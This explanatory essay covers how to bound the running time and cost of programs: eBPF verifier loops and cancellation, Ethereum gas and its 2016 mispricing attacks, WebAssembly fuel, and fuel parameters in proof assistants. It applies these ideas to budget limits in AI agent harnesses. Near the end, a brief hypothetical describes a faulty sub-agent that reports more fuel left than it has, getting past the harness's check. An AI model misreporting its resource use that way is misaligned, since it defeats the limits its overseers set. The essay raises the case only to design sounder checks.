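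The 800-second run was already long enough to cause harm. An eBPF program of this kind holds a read lock in a mechanism called RCU while it runs, and the kernel cannot free old copies of shared data until every reader that might be using them has finished. A program that keeps running therefore delays work elsewhere in the system, and the researchers observed the resulting stalls.

Linux 6.4 added open-coded iterators, another way to write loops that the verifier can check with little work. The program repeatedly requests the next item from the kernel, such as the next number in a range, and leaves the loop when there are no more. At each request, the verifier checks both possible outcomes. If no item is left, it follows the program to its exit. If there is another item, it follows the loop body until the program's state matches one it has already checked. Because the iterator must eventually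 run out, the verifier then treats the program as safe. As eBPF Docs explain, it doesn't matter at that point whether the loop makes one more pass or a million. This is true for memory safety, which is mostly what the verifier checks, but not for running time.

In the kernel mailing list discussion *Rethinking BPF safety*, Deng (2025) posted a program with two nested iterators of 100,000 items each. It prints a line on every inner pass and runs whenever the kernel switches tasks. At 1.2 microseconds per line, each switch would take more than three hours. Deng wrote that the verifier accepts the program even though it can freeze a computer, and called this an inherent flaw in BPF. Starovoitov replied that such rhetoric was unhelpful, and that anyone who wanted to abuse eBPF could have done so ten years earlier without loops.

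### Instructions that do not cost the same

Starovoitov's example was a hash table, a structure that normally finds an entry in one or two steps. An attacker can fill it with keys that are all stored in the same place, so the kernel has to search them one by one. A program that then looks up a single key contains no loop and few instructions, but the lookup is slow. Starovoitov described this as a known problem that developers were gradually fixing.

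The verifier counts a call to a helper as one instruction, whatever the helper does. Jia and colleagues analysed the 249 helpers in Linux 5.18 and counted how many other kernel functions each could call, directly or indirectly. The helper that fetches the current process's ID calls none, while the one that lets a program make certain system calls can call 4,845. About a third of the helpers (34.5%) can call 500 or more. These figures are minimums because the analysis ignored calls made through pointers.

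Those figures are counts of functions, not running times. Sahu and Williams list average times for some common helpers, ranging from 20 nanoseconds for taking and releasing a lock to 70 nanoseconds for setting an option on a network connection. In their example, printing a line takes over a microsecond. So a million simple instructions might take a millisecond, while printing a million lines would take more than a second.

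A limit on the number of instructions executed bounds running time only when combined with a known maximum time per instruction. For the hash table, that maximum depends on what other programs have stored there. Gas metering addresses the differences between instructions by assigning each one its own amount of gas.

### The endless loop that the verifier accepted

All of this assumes that the verifier works as intended. Sun (2023) reported to the kernel mailing list in October that the verifier had accepted a program with an infinite loop, which then locked up a processor.

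In Sun's simplified version, each pass copies a register, adds nine to the original, and repeats if the copy was at least nine, so the register keeps growing and the loop continues. The program also contains a branch that would shrink the register but never runs. The verifier could not rule out that branch and kept following it, and at some point it pruned the branch that does run. Sun suspected an error in the pruning logic but found the bug very hard to trace.

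The simplified program does terminate. After about 2 × 10^18 passes, the 64-bit register overflows, the copy falls below nine, and the loop exits. At one nanosecond per pass, this takes 65 years. A verifier that correctly proved termination could still have accepted it.

Verification would take too much computation without pruning, but pruning makes the verifier harder to get right. Jia and colleagues searched the kernel's change history for 2021 and 2022 and found 22 security-related bugs in the verifier, plus 18 in helpers. They argue that developers should stop relying on the verifier alone. They propose instead writing kernel programs in the safe part of the language Rust, which prevents memory errors, and using a timer to stop programs that run too long.

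### Stopping a program that is already running

Kernel developers still use the verifier, but they have added limits that apply while a program runs. Starovoitov introduced an instruction called may_goto, which a programmer places inside a loop. It does nothing until the loop has run for as long as the kernel allows, and then it jumps out. This exit lets the verifier accept a loop that would otherwise be unbounded. In the original version, a hidden counter triggers the exit after about eight million passes.

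Dwivedi replaced the counter with a clock, so that a loop can run for 250 milliseconds. Reading the clock on every pass would be slow, so the kernel reads it once every 65,535 passes. An empty loop gets through about 590 million passes before it stops. A loop whose body takes a millisecond would run for over a minute between two readings. Each function call also gets its own allowance, so nesting can still multiply the time. The Linux kernel commit acknowledges that a loop can overrun the 250 milliseconds, and postpones a limit on the whole program until the kernel can cancel programs.

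Cancelling a program is difficult because it may hold locks and other kernel resources (Alden 2025, *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs*). If the kernel stopped a program without releasing its lock, everything else that needed the lock would wait indefinitely. A program may also hold a reference, which marks an object as still in use. If nothing releases the reference, the kernel can never free the object. An ordinary process can be ended at once with a signal called sigkill, but in the exchange with Deng, Starovoitov said that "there is no easy way to sigkill bpf prog".

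One possible remedy is an unwind table, prepared in advance, that lists what to release at each point where the program might stop. Sahu and Williams note that it adds no overhead during a normal run. However, the kernel changes a program considerably while translating it into machine code, and the table must be updated to match every change. A mistake in the table would weaken the guarantee of memory safety.

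Deng proposed keeping the list during the run instead. The verifier already determines the largest number of resources a program can hold at once, so the kernel can reserve a table of that size and update it whenever the program acquires or releases a resource. Each update adds a small overhead, even in programs that nobody ever stops. Deng presented this as a temporary measure until the verifier could do this tracking in advance. A reader of Alden's article objected that releasing a lock is not enough if the program was halfway through changing the data it protected.

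*Fast-Path approach for BPF program Termination* (Sahu, 2025) suggests stopping a program by making it reach its own exit sooner. The verifier has checked that every path releases the resources it acquires, so the program already contains the cleanup code. To stop the program, the kernel replaces time-consuming helper calls with stubs that return immediately, usually with an error, and keeps the calls that release resources. The program then takes its error-handling branches and finishes quickly. Every replaced helper therefore needs a way to report failure. The helper that takes a lock had none, so Sahu and Williams had earlier asked for a change to it.

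In his reply, Dwivedi separated two problems that the proposal had combined: how to clean up, and how to decide when a program has run too long. He also pointed out ways around the limit. Someone could chain 32 programs that each use the whole time allowance, multiplying the limit by 32. And because the program keeps executing until its exit, it may call a kernel function to which someone has attached another eBPF program, which can stall in turn.

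Another reply raised the risk of corrupted data. Programs can write to shared tables without calling a helper, and those writes would still happen during the hurried exit. If the values depend on calls that the kernel has replaced with stubs, the program will store wrong results. Those results might harm applications that read the tables, though the kernel would be safe.

A later version by Sahu and Chintamaneni, from September 2025, includes a trigger that uses Linux's existing detector for stuck processors. The patch starts the termination when a processor appears to have been stuck for three-quarters of the time that would produce a warning. It handles long runs of bpf_loop, but it needs at least one other processor free to do the work and does not stop nested programs together.

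### Analysing loops without walking them

By 2026 developers were extending the clock-based loop limit to more types of processor. Srinivasan (2026) accepted a version for 64-bit PowerPC chips in June, and Jiang (2026) submitted one for RISC-V in July. Dwivedi was also experimenting with programs that can pause and resume later, according to *Suspending and resuming BPF programs*, a summary of a 2026 conference session. Pausing would suit long tasks, which currently have to run without interruption until they finish.

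Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, presented a way for the verifier to check ordinary loops without walking through each pass. Scalar evolution (SCEV) is a technique for describing how a variable changes from one pass to the next. If a loop starts with i at 0, adds 1 each time, and ends when i reaches 1,000, the analysis uses the starting value, step and exit condition to calculate that the loop makes at most 1,000 passes. The verifier then examines the body once with i standing for any value from 0 to 999. When it returns to the start of the loop, it finds nothing new, so it needs two visits instead of 1,000.

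The method works only for registers that change by a constant amount. If another register changes less regularly and its exact value matters, the verifier goes back to checking the loop one iteration at a time, and uses the calculated count to decide when to exit. The first version does not support some kinds of comparison, and it assumes without checking that no other part of the program overwrites values stored on the stack.

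Zingerman tested it on 6,705 programs, of which 382 had required the verifier to examine more than 10,000 instructions. Among these 382, the number of instructions examined fell by more than half for 89 programs and by 10 to 50% for 54, while 163 saw little change. In the best cases, it fell from between 230,000 and 340,000 to between 10,000 and 41,000. But 38 programs that had previously passed now failed, five of them because they reached the limit of one million instructions. Another 33 still passed but needed more work than before, in a few cases several times as much.

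The maximum number of passes through a loop is this analysis's most useful result for estimating running time. A tool could multiply these static bounds together to calculate an upper bound on the number of instructions executed. Zingerman uses them to shorten verification. If the kernel adopts the method without adding such a calculation, the number of instructions the verifier examines will no longer limit the number executed, even for ordinary loops.

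### When one instruction is an hour-long tool call

An agent plan may consist of a single instruction that calls a tool to run a company's full software test suite, which takes an hour. The plan passes any instruction limit, because it contains one instruction, a checker examines one, and the harness executes one. The reviewer can't learn from this how long the plan will run. In eBPF, the helpers timed by Sahu and Williams take tens of times as long as a simple instruction. An hour-long tool call takes more than three trillion times as long as a one-nanosecond addition.

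An execution limit that counts tool calls caps how often the plan can act on the outside world. If each call can send one email, a limit of 50 calls means no more than 50 emails. Turn limits in agent software work this way. To limit time as well, the harness has to cap how long each call can run. With a cap of one hour and no parallel calls, 50 calls take at most 50 hours, plus any time the plan spends between them.

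Cutting off a call after an hour raises the same cleanup problem as stopping a kernel program. The verifier tracks which resources an eBPF program holds at each point, but if a plan has rented a server through a tool call, the harness needs its own record of the rental and a way to cancel it.

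## How does gas metering bound cost?

Gas is a budget from which a machine subtracts a set amount for each operation, halting the program when too little is left for the next one. The best-known system that uses gas is Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record that many computers store and update in step). Anyone can store a program there, called a smart contract, or run one by sending a transaction. Every computer that checks the record repeats the run, so without a limit, a single endless loop could hold up the whole network.

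### A loop that runs out of gas

Contracts run on the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), which keeps its working values on a stack. In ethereum.org's reference table, *Opcodes for the EVM*, an addition costs 3 gas and a multiplication 5. Glen, Glen and Silva (2025) list the current prices of jumps in *EIP-7904*, one of the numbered proposals by which developers change Ethereum. These prices are enough to follow an endless loop to the point where it halts:

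```
PUSH 0      3 gas   start a counter at 0
JUMPDEST    1 gas   mark the place to return to
PUSH 1      3 gas
ADD         3 gas   add 1 to the counter
PUSH 2      3 gas   the position of the mark
JUMP        8 gas   return to the mark
```

The first line runs once, and each pass through the other five costs 18 gas.

The sender of a transaction sets its gas limit, say 100,000. The machine first deducts a fixed 21,000 for the transaction itself and 3 for the opening line, which leaves 78,997. It then completes 4,388 passes, which use 78,984 gas and leave 13. The next pass uses 10 gas before it reaches the jump. The jump requires 8 gas and only 3 remain, so the machine halts without jumping.

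According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) Exceptions*, a halt of this kind ends execution at once and uses up all the gas. A contract that stops itself with the REVERT instruction keeps its unused gas. Either way, the machine undoes the contract's changes. *Termination of Ethereum's Smart Contracts* (Genet, Jensen and Sauvage, 2020) gives the example of a contract that raises a stored number from 4 to 5. If it runs out of gas, the number stays at 4, the sender loses the whole payment, and the operator who ran the contract keeps it.

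The largest possible fee is the gas limit times the price per unit of gas, and the sender knows both before the run. Perez and Livshits (2020) found in *Broken Metre* that 100,000 gas cost about 13 cents at the median price in late 2019 and early 2020.

Gas limits stop long loops as well as endless ones. A loop that counts down from 10,000 and uses 26 gas per pass needs about 281,000 gas, including the fixed charge. With a limit of 100,000, it halts during pass 3,039, and the sender gets the same error as for the endless loop.

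### Why every contract stops

Bitcoin prevents endless programs through the design of its language, Script, which Genet and colleagues note has no loops. Ethereum's language is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation, including endless ones, so only a contract's limited gas budget guarantees that it stops.

The amount of gas left is in effect a ranking function for every program, because it falls with every operation that uses gas. Genet and colleagues list three operations that use none, STOP, RETURN and REVERT, and each ends the contract's execution.

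The full proof is harder because contracts can call each other. Under the Yellow Paper, Ethereum's formal specification, a caller's gas falls only when the call returns. A contract that keeps calling itself can therefore continue without any recorded drop in gas until it reaches the limit of 1,024 nested calls. Genet and colleagues found a quantity that does fall, which they calculated from the whole stack of unfinished calls, and checked their proof with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Their proof assumes only that gas charges are positive and that nesting has some limit, so it still holds when developers change the charges. Working implementations of the EVM subtract the gas when the call is made, which makes termination much easier to prove.

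Some contracts loop over all their users, and once there are enough users, every transaction that runs the loop runs out of gas and the machine reverses it. Retrying doesn't help if the loop needs more gas than any transaction may have. Perez and Livshits describe an analysis tool, MadMax, that searches for such contracts because the fault can lock up the money they hold.

### The attacks of 2016

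Like an execution limit, a gas limit bounds running time only if the time per unit has a known maximum. In September 2016, attackers exploited EXTCODESIZE, an instruction that looks up the size of another contract's code. It cost 20 gas but made each computer search its disk, which took a very long time per unit of gas. The attackers sent transactions containing huge numbers of these lookups. When Perez and Livshits replayed the transactions, each took 20 to 80 seconds, compared with a few milliseconds for an average transaction. During the attack, the rate at which the network produced blocks (batches of transactions) fell by more than half.

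A second attack used SUICIDE, an instruction that destroys a contract and sends its remaining money to an address. The instruction was free at the time, even when the address was new and every computer had to create an account for it. The attackers created so many accounts that some computers ran short of memory.

Developers raised the gas charge for EXTCODESIZE to 700 and for SUICIDE to 5,000, plus the normal charge if SUICIDE created an account. Genet and colleagues record two rounds of increases, covering eight instructions in October 2016 and one more in November. They call gas a fragile protection against such attacks. Their termination proof also applied to the attackers' contracts, all of which stopped within their gas limits.

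### How closely gas follows time and memory

Perez and Livshits then looked for mispriced operations systematically. They modified an Ethereum client, the software that each participating computer runs, to record time and memory use, and re-executed two and a half months of past transactions from 2018. Even simple arithmetic was unevenly priced:

| Instruction | Gas | Average time | Time per unit of gas |
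|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | 3 | 82 ns | 27 ns |
| MUL (multiply) | 5 | 97 ns | 19 ns |
| DIV (divide) | 5 | 476 ns | 95 ns |
| EXP (raise to a power) | about 51 | 288 ns | 6 ns |

A unit of gas spent on division bought about 17 times as much processor time as one spent on powers.

They also measured how well gas predicted the use of each resource, in 100,000 blocks from before the October 2016 repricing and 100,000 from after it. A correlation of 1 means that gas and the resource rise in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The correlation rose from 0.775 to 0.907 for newly allocated storage and from 0.545 to 0.755 for memory. For processor time, which they approximated by elapsed time, it fell from 0.528 to 0.507. A correlation of 0.507 is moderate and means that gas accounts for about a quarter of the variation in time, so they overstate the result when they describe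 processor time as seemingly "completely uncorrelated" with gas.

Storing a value uses far more gas than multiplying. In one example, a five-instruction program multiplies 2 by 3 and stores the answer. It uses 20,014 gas on top of the fixed charge, and 20,000 of that is for storing the answer.

A fixed gas charge is especially unsuitable for reading stored data, because a read is faster when the data is already in memory. Perez and Livshits ran 100 large contracts with and without clearing the operating system's cache between runs. With the cache intact, the contracts ran 24 to 33 times faster for the same gas.

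An attacker can choose the worst programs, so a good average correlation would not have protected the network. The researchers searched for such programs with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates from the previous round. It began with random programs weighted towards instructions that were slow for the gas they used, and selected those that used the least gas per second. The programs had about 4,000 instructions and no loops. A loop would have been no slower than repeated code, and might have been faster because its data would be cached after the first pass.

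The average transaction on their machine used about 20 million gas per second. The first generation of programs used 1.25 million gas per second, and generation 243 used about 107,000. At that last rate, 9.9 million gas, roughly a full block at the time, took 93 seconds, compared with half a second at the average rate. Ethereum was producing a block about every 13 seconds, and the researchers estimated that for about 74 cents per block, an attacker could prevent ordinary computers from keeping up.

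These figures come from modest hardware, and Perez and Livshits did not know how many of the network's computers were comparable. Parity, another client, took 47 seconds on the same machine and 18 on a faster one. Geth, the most widely used client, took 76 seconds. After the researchers reported the problem, Geth's developers supplied a version with faster storage access that took 3.3 seconds, with no change in gas prices. The maximum time per unit of gas therefore depends on the software and hardware as well as the price table.

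### Limits and prices since 2025

Until recently, a single transaction could use all the gas in a block. Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024), in *EIP-7825*, proposed a cap of 16,777,216 (2^24) gas per transaction. Computers on the network reject any transaction with a higher gas limit, and any block that contains one, before running it. The Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* date Fusaka, the upgrade that introduced the cap, to 3 December 2025. *Capping Transaction Gas*, a study of 252 million transactions over six months, found that the cap would affect only a small number of sophisticated users, each of whom would have paid at most 0.27 ether (Ethereum's currency) extra.

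The endless loop completes 930,900 passes before it reaches the gas cap. The cap also bounds memory, because the gas charge grows faster than the amount of memory used. The charge for w words of 32 bytes is 3w + w²/512 gas, so a single contract call can use at most about 2.9 megabytes.

Developers now base proposed gas prices on measurements. *Repricing Methodology* describes a process that runs artificial blocks, each stressing one operation, and estimates the time per operation separately for each client, excluding the time taken by supporting instructions. The process then converts the results to gas at a fixed rate and selects the worst case. A bound needs the worst case because a price based on the average would be too low for the slowest client.

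Proposals for repricing arithmetic have shifted from lowering gas charges to raising some of them. In February 2025, Glen and colleagues proposed cutting most computing operations to between 1 and 3 gas, after tests on seven EVM implementations. That September, Silva (2025), in *EVM resources and gas costs*, still thought the gas charges for basic computing instructions could be lower. A later preliminary list on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site instead raises several of them, with division going from 5 gas to 15. At the speeds Perez and Livshits measured, division would go from 95 nanoseconds per unit of gas to 32, which is close to the figure for addition. The two approaches differ less than they seem to, because only the proportions between prices matter when developers can also change the total gas allowed in a block.

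As the record has grown, the gas charge for reading stored data has again become too low for the work involved. According to ethereum.org's page on the next upgrade, *Glamsterdam*, the underpriced instructions include EXTCODESIZE, which requires two database reads. The attackers used this instruction in 2016. The upgrade is due to raise the gas charges for such instructions.

In the same upgrade, *EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025) would separate execution gas, charged for running the program, from state gas, charged for data that every computer must then keep. Each new byte would cost 1,530 state gas. A new storage entry counts as 64 bytes, so it would cost 97,920 gas instead of 20,000. The cap of 16,777,216 would apply only to execution gas.

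Suppose a sender sets a limit of 20 million gas. The 3,222,784 gas above the cap goes into a reserve that can be used only for storing new data. The reserve covers 32 new storage entries and most of a 33rd, and the ordinary budget covers the rest. Computation cannot use the reserve, so an endless loop still halts at the cap, and the sender gets the reserve back.

Separate metering would let the network fit more into each block, since a block would be full only when one of the two totals reached its limit. *Two-resource metered-gas equations for EIP-8037* estimates that if new data accounts for half of all gas, giving it a separate limit leaves room for about twice as much of everything else. The post also discusses EIP-8011, a rival metering scheme, and EIP-8075, which would adjust the price of new data to reach a target growth rate. Under EIP-8037, the sender would still set only one number.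 New data can use up the ordinary budget once the reserve is empty, so the sender could not allow a lot of computation but only a little storage.

Glamsterdam reached the Sepolia test network on 6 October 2026. The Ethereum Foundation postponed the next test, on the Hoodi network. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* that both repricings will go ahead there unchanged. Developers had not confirmed a date for the main network when ethereum.org last updated its page.

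A change in prices can break a working program. The five-instruction program that stores a product currently finishes within a limit of 50,000 gas, but it would run out under the new storage price. The Ethereum Foundation has warned that tools with a fixed maximum gas limit will fail after the upgrade until their developers update them. A reviewer who approves a gas limit relies on the price table in force that day.

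### Counting operations or checking a clock

WebAssembly is a compact program format that browsers and servers use to run code in isolation. Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly engine, has two ways to stop a program that runs too long. The first is a form of gas called fuel. Most instructions use one unit of fuel, and the program stops when none is left. The second uses a separate thread to advance a shared counter at regular intervals. The program checks whether the counter has reached a deadline at the start of each function and each loop iteration.

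Fuel is deterministic, so a run with the same program, input and fuel halts at the same instruction on any machine. With a time limit, a program gets less done on a slow or busy machine, so it may finish on one run and fail on the next. Ethereum could not use a timer to decide whether a transaction succeeds, because its computers would reach different outcomes. With fuel, a reviewer investigating a halt can also reproduce it exactly.

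The timer slows programs down less than fuel does, because the program only compares two numbers from time to time. With fuel, the program has to keep its own count as it runs, although an engine can reduce the work by adding up the fuel for a stretch of code without jumps and subtracting the total at once.

Charging one unit for almost every instruction also recreates Ethereum's pricing problem, since a division uses no more fuel than an addition even though it takes longer. Neither method covers the time a program spends waiting for a function outside WebAssembly, such as one that makes a network request, so the engine's operator has to limit those calls separately. An operator can use both fuel, for a repeatable limit on computation, and a timer, for a limit on elapsed time.

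### Halting an agent plan halfway

An agent harness can copy most of Ethereum's accounting. It can keep a price table for model and tool calls, check each price against the remaining budget before the call, and refuse calls the budget cannot cover. The EVM can calculate an instruction's price from the instruction, its arguments and the current state. The price of a model call also depends on the length of the reply, so the harness has to deduct the maximum before the call and refund the difference afterward. Mispricing is also a problem here, because if the table charges the same for every tool call, a plan can spend its whole budget on the slowest tool.

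The harness mostly cannot reverse a halted run the way Ethereum can. Ethereum can undo a halted transaction because the transaction changes only the shared record, and no other transaction acts on those changes until the run has succeeded. The harness can delete a draft or restore a file from a copy, but it cannot unsend an email, and getting a payment back may require the recipient's agreement.

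For example, a plan to refund 200 customers might pay each one, send an email and then mark the customer as refunded in a database, which takes 600 calls in total. If the harness allows only 500, it halts after 166 complete refunds, when customer 167 has received the money and the email but has not been marked as refunded. If someone later reruns the plan for all unmarked customers, customer 167 gets paid twice. On Ethereum, the same halt would undo all the refunds and cost only the fee. The harness did enforce its budget, but the reviewer approved 200 complete refunds and never considered that the plan might stop partway through one.

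The harness could have avoided the problem by comparing the 600 calls with the limit of 500 before starting, but this requires an upper bound on the number of calls the plan will make. Without one, it can still start each customer only if at least three calls remain, enough to finish that customer. The run would then stop after 498 calls, with 166 customers finished and the rest untouched.

This does not protect against a call that fails partway. If a payment service processes a refund but its reply gets lost, the harness cannot determine whether the customer has the money. Some payment services accept a unique identifier with each request and ignore repeats with the same identifier, so the harness can safely try again.

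A plan can also do all its searching, calculating and drafting first, and leave payments and emails to the end. If the budget runs out during the first stage, the harness can discard the drafts and nobody outside is affected. A reviewer can also inspect the finished list of payments before the second stage begins. This order works only if the later steps don't depend on replies to the earlier ones. An agent negotiating with a supplier, for example, has to send one message before it can draft the next.

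Cleaning up after a halt also uses resources. When one EVM contract calls another, it can pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas, a rule that Silva and colleagues retain for execution gas. A caller with a million gas left therefore keeps at least 15,625. If the called contract runs out, the machine reverses only that contract's changes, and the caller can use the gas it kept to respond. A harness can similarly reserve part of an agent's budget to cancel rented servers, correct the database and report where the run stopped to a person. A fixed fraction may not be enough, because cancelling forty bookings takes more calls than cancelling one. The reserve has to grow as the plan adds actions the agent might need to undo.

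## What does a fuel parameter bound?

A fuel parameter is a number that a recursive function takes as an extra argument and reduces at each call, so that the function must stop when the number reaches zero. It is part of the program, whereas gas and Wasmtime's fuel are tracked by the machine that runs the program. A fuel parameter can limit either the depth of nested calls or the total number of calls, depending on how the program passes it on. For an agent that calls itself twice at each step, a fuel of 20 allows 20 steps if it limits the total, but over a million if it limits the depth.

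### An interpreter with a fuel parameter

The technique comes from proof assistants such as HOL and Coq, which are programs that check mathematical proofs. Functions in these systems must be total, because from a definition such as f(x) = f(x) + 1 one could prove that 0 = 1. But an interpreter for an ordinary programming language runs forever whenever the program it interprets does. Kumar and Myreen (2018), in *Clocked Definitions in HOL*, solve this by adding a number, which they call a clock. In plainer notation, one of their interpreters looks like this:

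```
run(program, state, fuel):
    if program is "x = e":
        return state with x set to the value of e
    if program is "A; B":
        middle = run(A, state, fuel)
        if middle is OUT_OF_FUEL: return OUT_OF_FUEL
        return run(B, middle, fuel)
    if program is "if b then A else B":
        if b is true in state: return run(A, state, fuel)
        return run(B, state, fuel)
    if program is "while b do A":
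        if b is false in state: return state
        if fuel is 0: return OUT_OF_FUEL
        return run("A; while b do A", state, fuel - 1)
```

Given the endless loop `while true do x = x + 1` and a fuel of 3, the interpreter makes three passes, runs out of fuel, and returns OUT_OF_FUEL. It stops on every program, and the proof uses a pair ordered lexicographically, first by fuel and then by the size of the program still to run. Only the interpreter's last line makes that program larger, and it also lowers the fuel.

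The interpreter could instead lower the fuel at every recursive call, and HOL would then prove termination automatically. Kumar and Myreen advise against this because every later proof has to deal with the fuel. Even adding an instruction that does nothing would change how much fuel a program needs.

A total language cannot express its own interpreter, but it can express one with a fuel parameter, because this version may return OUT_OF_FUEL instead of an answer. In *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, McBride (2015) argues on similar grounds that programmers need not give up Turing-completeness to get totality. A total program can describe the steps of any Turing machine and carry out as many of them as the fuel allows. Idris, a language whose compiler can check that functions are total, has a library module based partly on this paper. The module, *Data.Recursion.Free*, runs such descriptions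 for a while, or to completion if the programmer can prove that they finish.

There are ways other than fuel to handle programs that never terminate. In the mailing-list discussion *Progress + Preservation = Evaluation*, Wadler (2018) recalls considering one for a textbook's interpreter but choosing a step count because it was simpler to explain. *Big-Stop Semantics* (2025) avoids fuel by describing every finite beginning of a run. This may suit proofs, but it gives a reviewer no limit to set.

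### Depth and total steps

For a program of the form "A; B", the interpreter gives its full fuel to A and then the same amount to B, however much A has used. The following program therefore finishes on a fuel of 20:

```
x = 20
while x > 0:
    x = x - 1
    y = x
    while y > 0:
        y = y - 1
```

The outer loop makes 20 passes, and the inner loop makes 19 + 18 + ... + 0 = 190, for a total of 210 passes. A third loop nested inside these two could raise the total to 1,350, and twenty nested loops could raise it to 1,048,575, all with the same fuel of 20.

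When a function copies its fuel to every call in this way, the fuel limits depth, the number of calls that can be unfinished at once. To limit the total number of calls, the function has to thread the fuel, which means returning what is left along with its result so that the next call starts with that amount. Kumar and Myreen's second interpreter does this, and it needs a fuel of 210 for the program above.

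With threaded fuel, the limit on loop passes also limits the number of instructions executed. Each instruction in the program's text can run at most once between consecutive reductions of the fuel. A program with 50 instructions and a fuel of 1,000 therefore executes at most 50 × 1,001 = 50,050 instructions.

Copied fuel allows far more work when a function calls itself more than once. Let U(n) be the largest number of calls that a fuel of n permits if each call uses one unit and makes two more calls. Then U(0) = 0 and U(n) = 1 + 2U(n − 1), so U(n) = 2^n − 1. With other numbers of self-calls, a fuel of 20 permits:

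| Self-calls per step | Steps with copied fuel | Cost at one cent a step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $0.20 |
| 2 | 1,048,575 | $10,485.75 |
| 3 | 1,743,392,200 | $17,433,922.00 |

Threaded fuel permits 20 steps in every row.

Useful programs reach these numbers. Merge sort divides a list in half, sorts each half by calling itself, and merges the results. On a list of 524,288 items, it makes 1,048,575 calls, nested 20 deep. *Library Cpdt.GeneralRec*, a textbook chapter on recursion that Coq's basic rules do not accept, uses merge sort as its running example. A programmer who adds fuel to merge sort only to satisfy a proof assistant can reasonably copy that example, because a computer makes a million of these calls in very little time. A million calls to a language model would take much longer.

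McBride describes his own scheme as using one unit of petrol for each recursive call. His code behaves differently, because each unit expands every call that is still waiting, so the petrol limits depth. One of the functions in the paper shows how large the difference can be:

- fusc(0) = 0
- fusc(n + 1) = 1 + fusc(fusc(n))

The function returns its input, but each level calls the level below it twice. Given 20 units of petrol, fusc(20) finishes after 2,097,151 calls. This is about twice U(20), because McBride's first call uses no petrol.

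A depth limit still restricts how much memory unfinished calls can occupy, which is one reason to have a limit like Ethereum's 1,024 nested calls in addition to gas. It can also limit elapsed time if calls run in parallel. Suppose each agent takes ten seconds and then starts two others that work independently. With 20 levels, the run takes 200 seconds if all the agents at a level can work at once and 121 days if they take turns, although the bill is the same in both cases.

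The nesting limits in *Language-Based Agent Control* are also copied fuel. They do not limit how many sub-agents a program starts at each level, so even the figures in the table would not be upper bounds.

### An agent loop with a disputed cost bound

Liu's $\lambda_A$, the formal language for composing agents, has a loop called fix_n that is meant to run at most n times. The programmer supplies the loop's body, a function that takes the current input and a reference to the loop with n reduced by one. The body can call this reference to continue. When n reaches zero, the loop returns its input unchanged.

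Liu's termination theorem limits this loop to n unfoldings, or runs of its body. A second theorem limits the loop's resource use to n times the most that any single call uses. The proof of the first theorem assumes that each run of the body calls the loop at most once, and the proof of the second relies on the first.

The typing rules do not enforce this assumption. They require only that the body take a function from some type to itself and produce another function of that kind. Liu keeps the usual rules for variables and function calls, which let a function use its argument any number of times. The rules therefore accept this body:

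```
body(self, x):
    y = model(x)
    return self(self(y))
```

The loop makes one model call with n = 1, three with n = 2, seven with n = 3, and 1,048,575 with n = 20. At one cent per call, the run with n = 20 costs $10,485.75, while the theorem gives a maximum of $0.20. The loop still terminates because each self-call has a smaller n, but n limits only the depth of the recursion.

Liu also checked much of the theory in Coq (1,519 lines, 42 theorems). The verified results include termination but not the cost bound. Since the limit of n unfoldings does not hold for this body, the Coq theorem presumably is weaker or includes the missing assumption. Either way, it would not establish the cost bound for every loop the typing rules accept.

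The cost bound can also be too low for loops that call themselves only once. The maximum of $0.20 leaves out the tool call in each step, and elsewhere the paper gives $0.40 for the same 20 steps. That is 40 calls at one cent each, and one cent must cover even late calls, in which the model may have to reread a long conversation. A loop's body can also contain another loop. If each of 20 outer steps runs an inner loop of 20 steps, with one model call per inner step, the total is 400 calls and $4.00. The theorem still gives $0.20, because no single call costs more than a cent.

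Liu compared the predicted maximum with the actual number of calls for five agents:

| Agent | n | Predicted maximum | Actual calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial of 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Factorial of 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Research agent | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Self-learning function | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Refinement loop | 5 | 10 | 3 |

No agent exceeded its prediction. The last three stayed well below it, which Liu attributes to agents finishing before they reach the cap. But all five appear to call themselves at most once per step, so the test could not have revealed the problem with two self-calls. For the last three agents, Liu also allowed two calls per step, twice what the theorem allows.

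Most agents in use today probably satisfy the missing assumption. Liu's translation of an ordinary tool-using agent produces a body that either finishes or runs one tool and calls the loop once. The bound fails for programs that a person or model writes directly in the language if the body calls the loop more than once. A reviewer would have to check the number of calls, because the typing rules do not check it.

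### Two ways to repair the bound

The first repair is to thread the fuel. In this version the loop returns two things, a result and the fuel left over:

```
loop(x, fuel):
    if fuel is 0: return OUT_OF_FUEL, 0
    y = model(x)
    if y is finished: return y, fuel - 1
    z, left = loop(y, fuel - 1)
    if z is OUT_OF_FUEL: return OUT_OF_FUEL, 0
    return loop(z, left)
```

The body still contains two self-calls, but each model call uses one unit of fuel and nothing replenishes it, so a fuel of 20 allows at most 20 model calls.

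Termination is harder to prove for threaded fuel, because the second recursive call depends on the fuel that the first one returns. The proof has to show that the first call never returns more fuel than it received. Kumar and Myreen use a small wrapper, fix_clock, which checks the fuel after each call and resets it to the earlier value if it has increased. Once HOL has accepted the definition, they prove that the fuel never increases and remove the wrapper.

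For agents, such a check would guarantee that the run terminates, but not that it stays within its fuel limit. A faulty sub-agent could receive 19 units, use ten of them, and report that 19 are left. The check would pass because the count had not increased, and the next sub-agent would start with ten units too many. The harness should therefore keep the count itself and subtract a unit before every model call, instead of relying on the count an agent returns.

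Threading also assumes that the calls happen one after another. If two sub-agents run in parallel, the second starts before the first's leftover fuel is known. The harness can divide the fuel between them, for example by giving one ten units and the other nine, or have both draw on one shared counter. Dividing is more predictable but may leave one sub-agent short while the other has fuel to spare.

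The second repair is to let the body use its reference to the loop only once. The type system has to track the reference wherever it goes, because the body could pass it to a helper function that applies its argument twice. Counting how often the reference appears in the program's text would miss the second use. Affine type systems do this tracking. They can still let both branches of an if-statement mention the reference, since a run follows only one of them.

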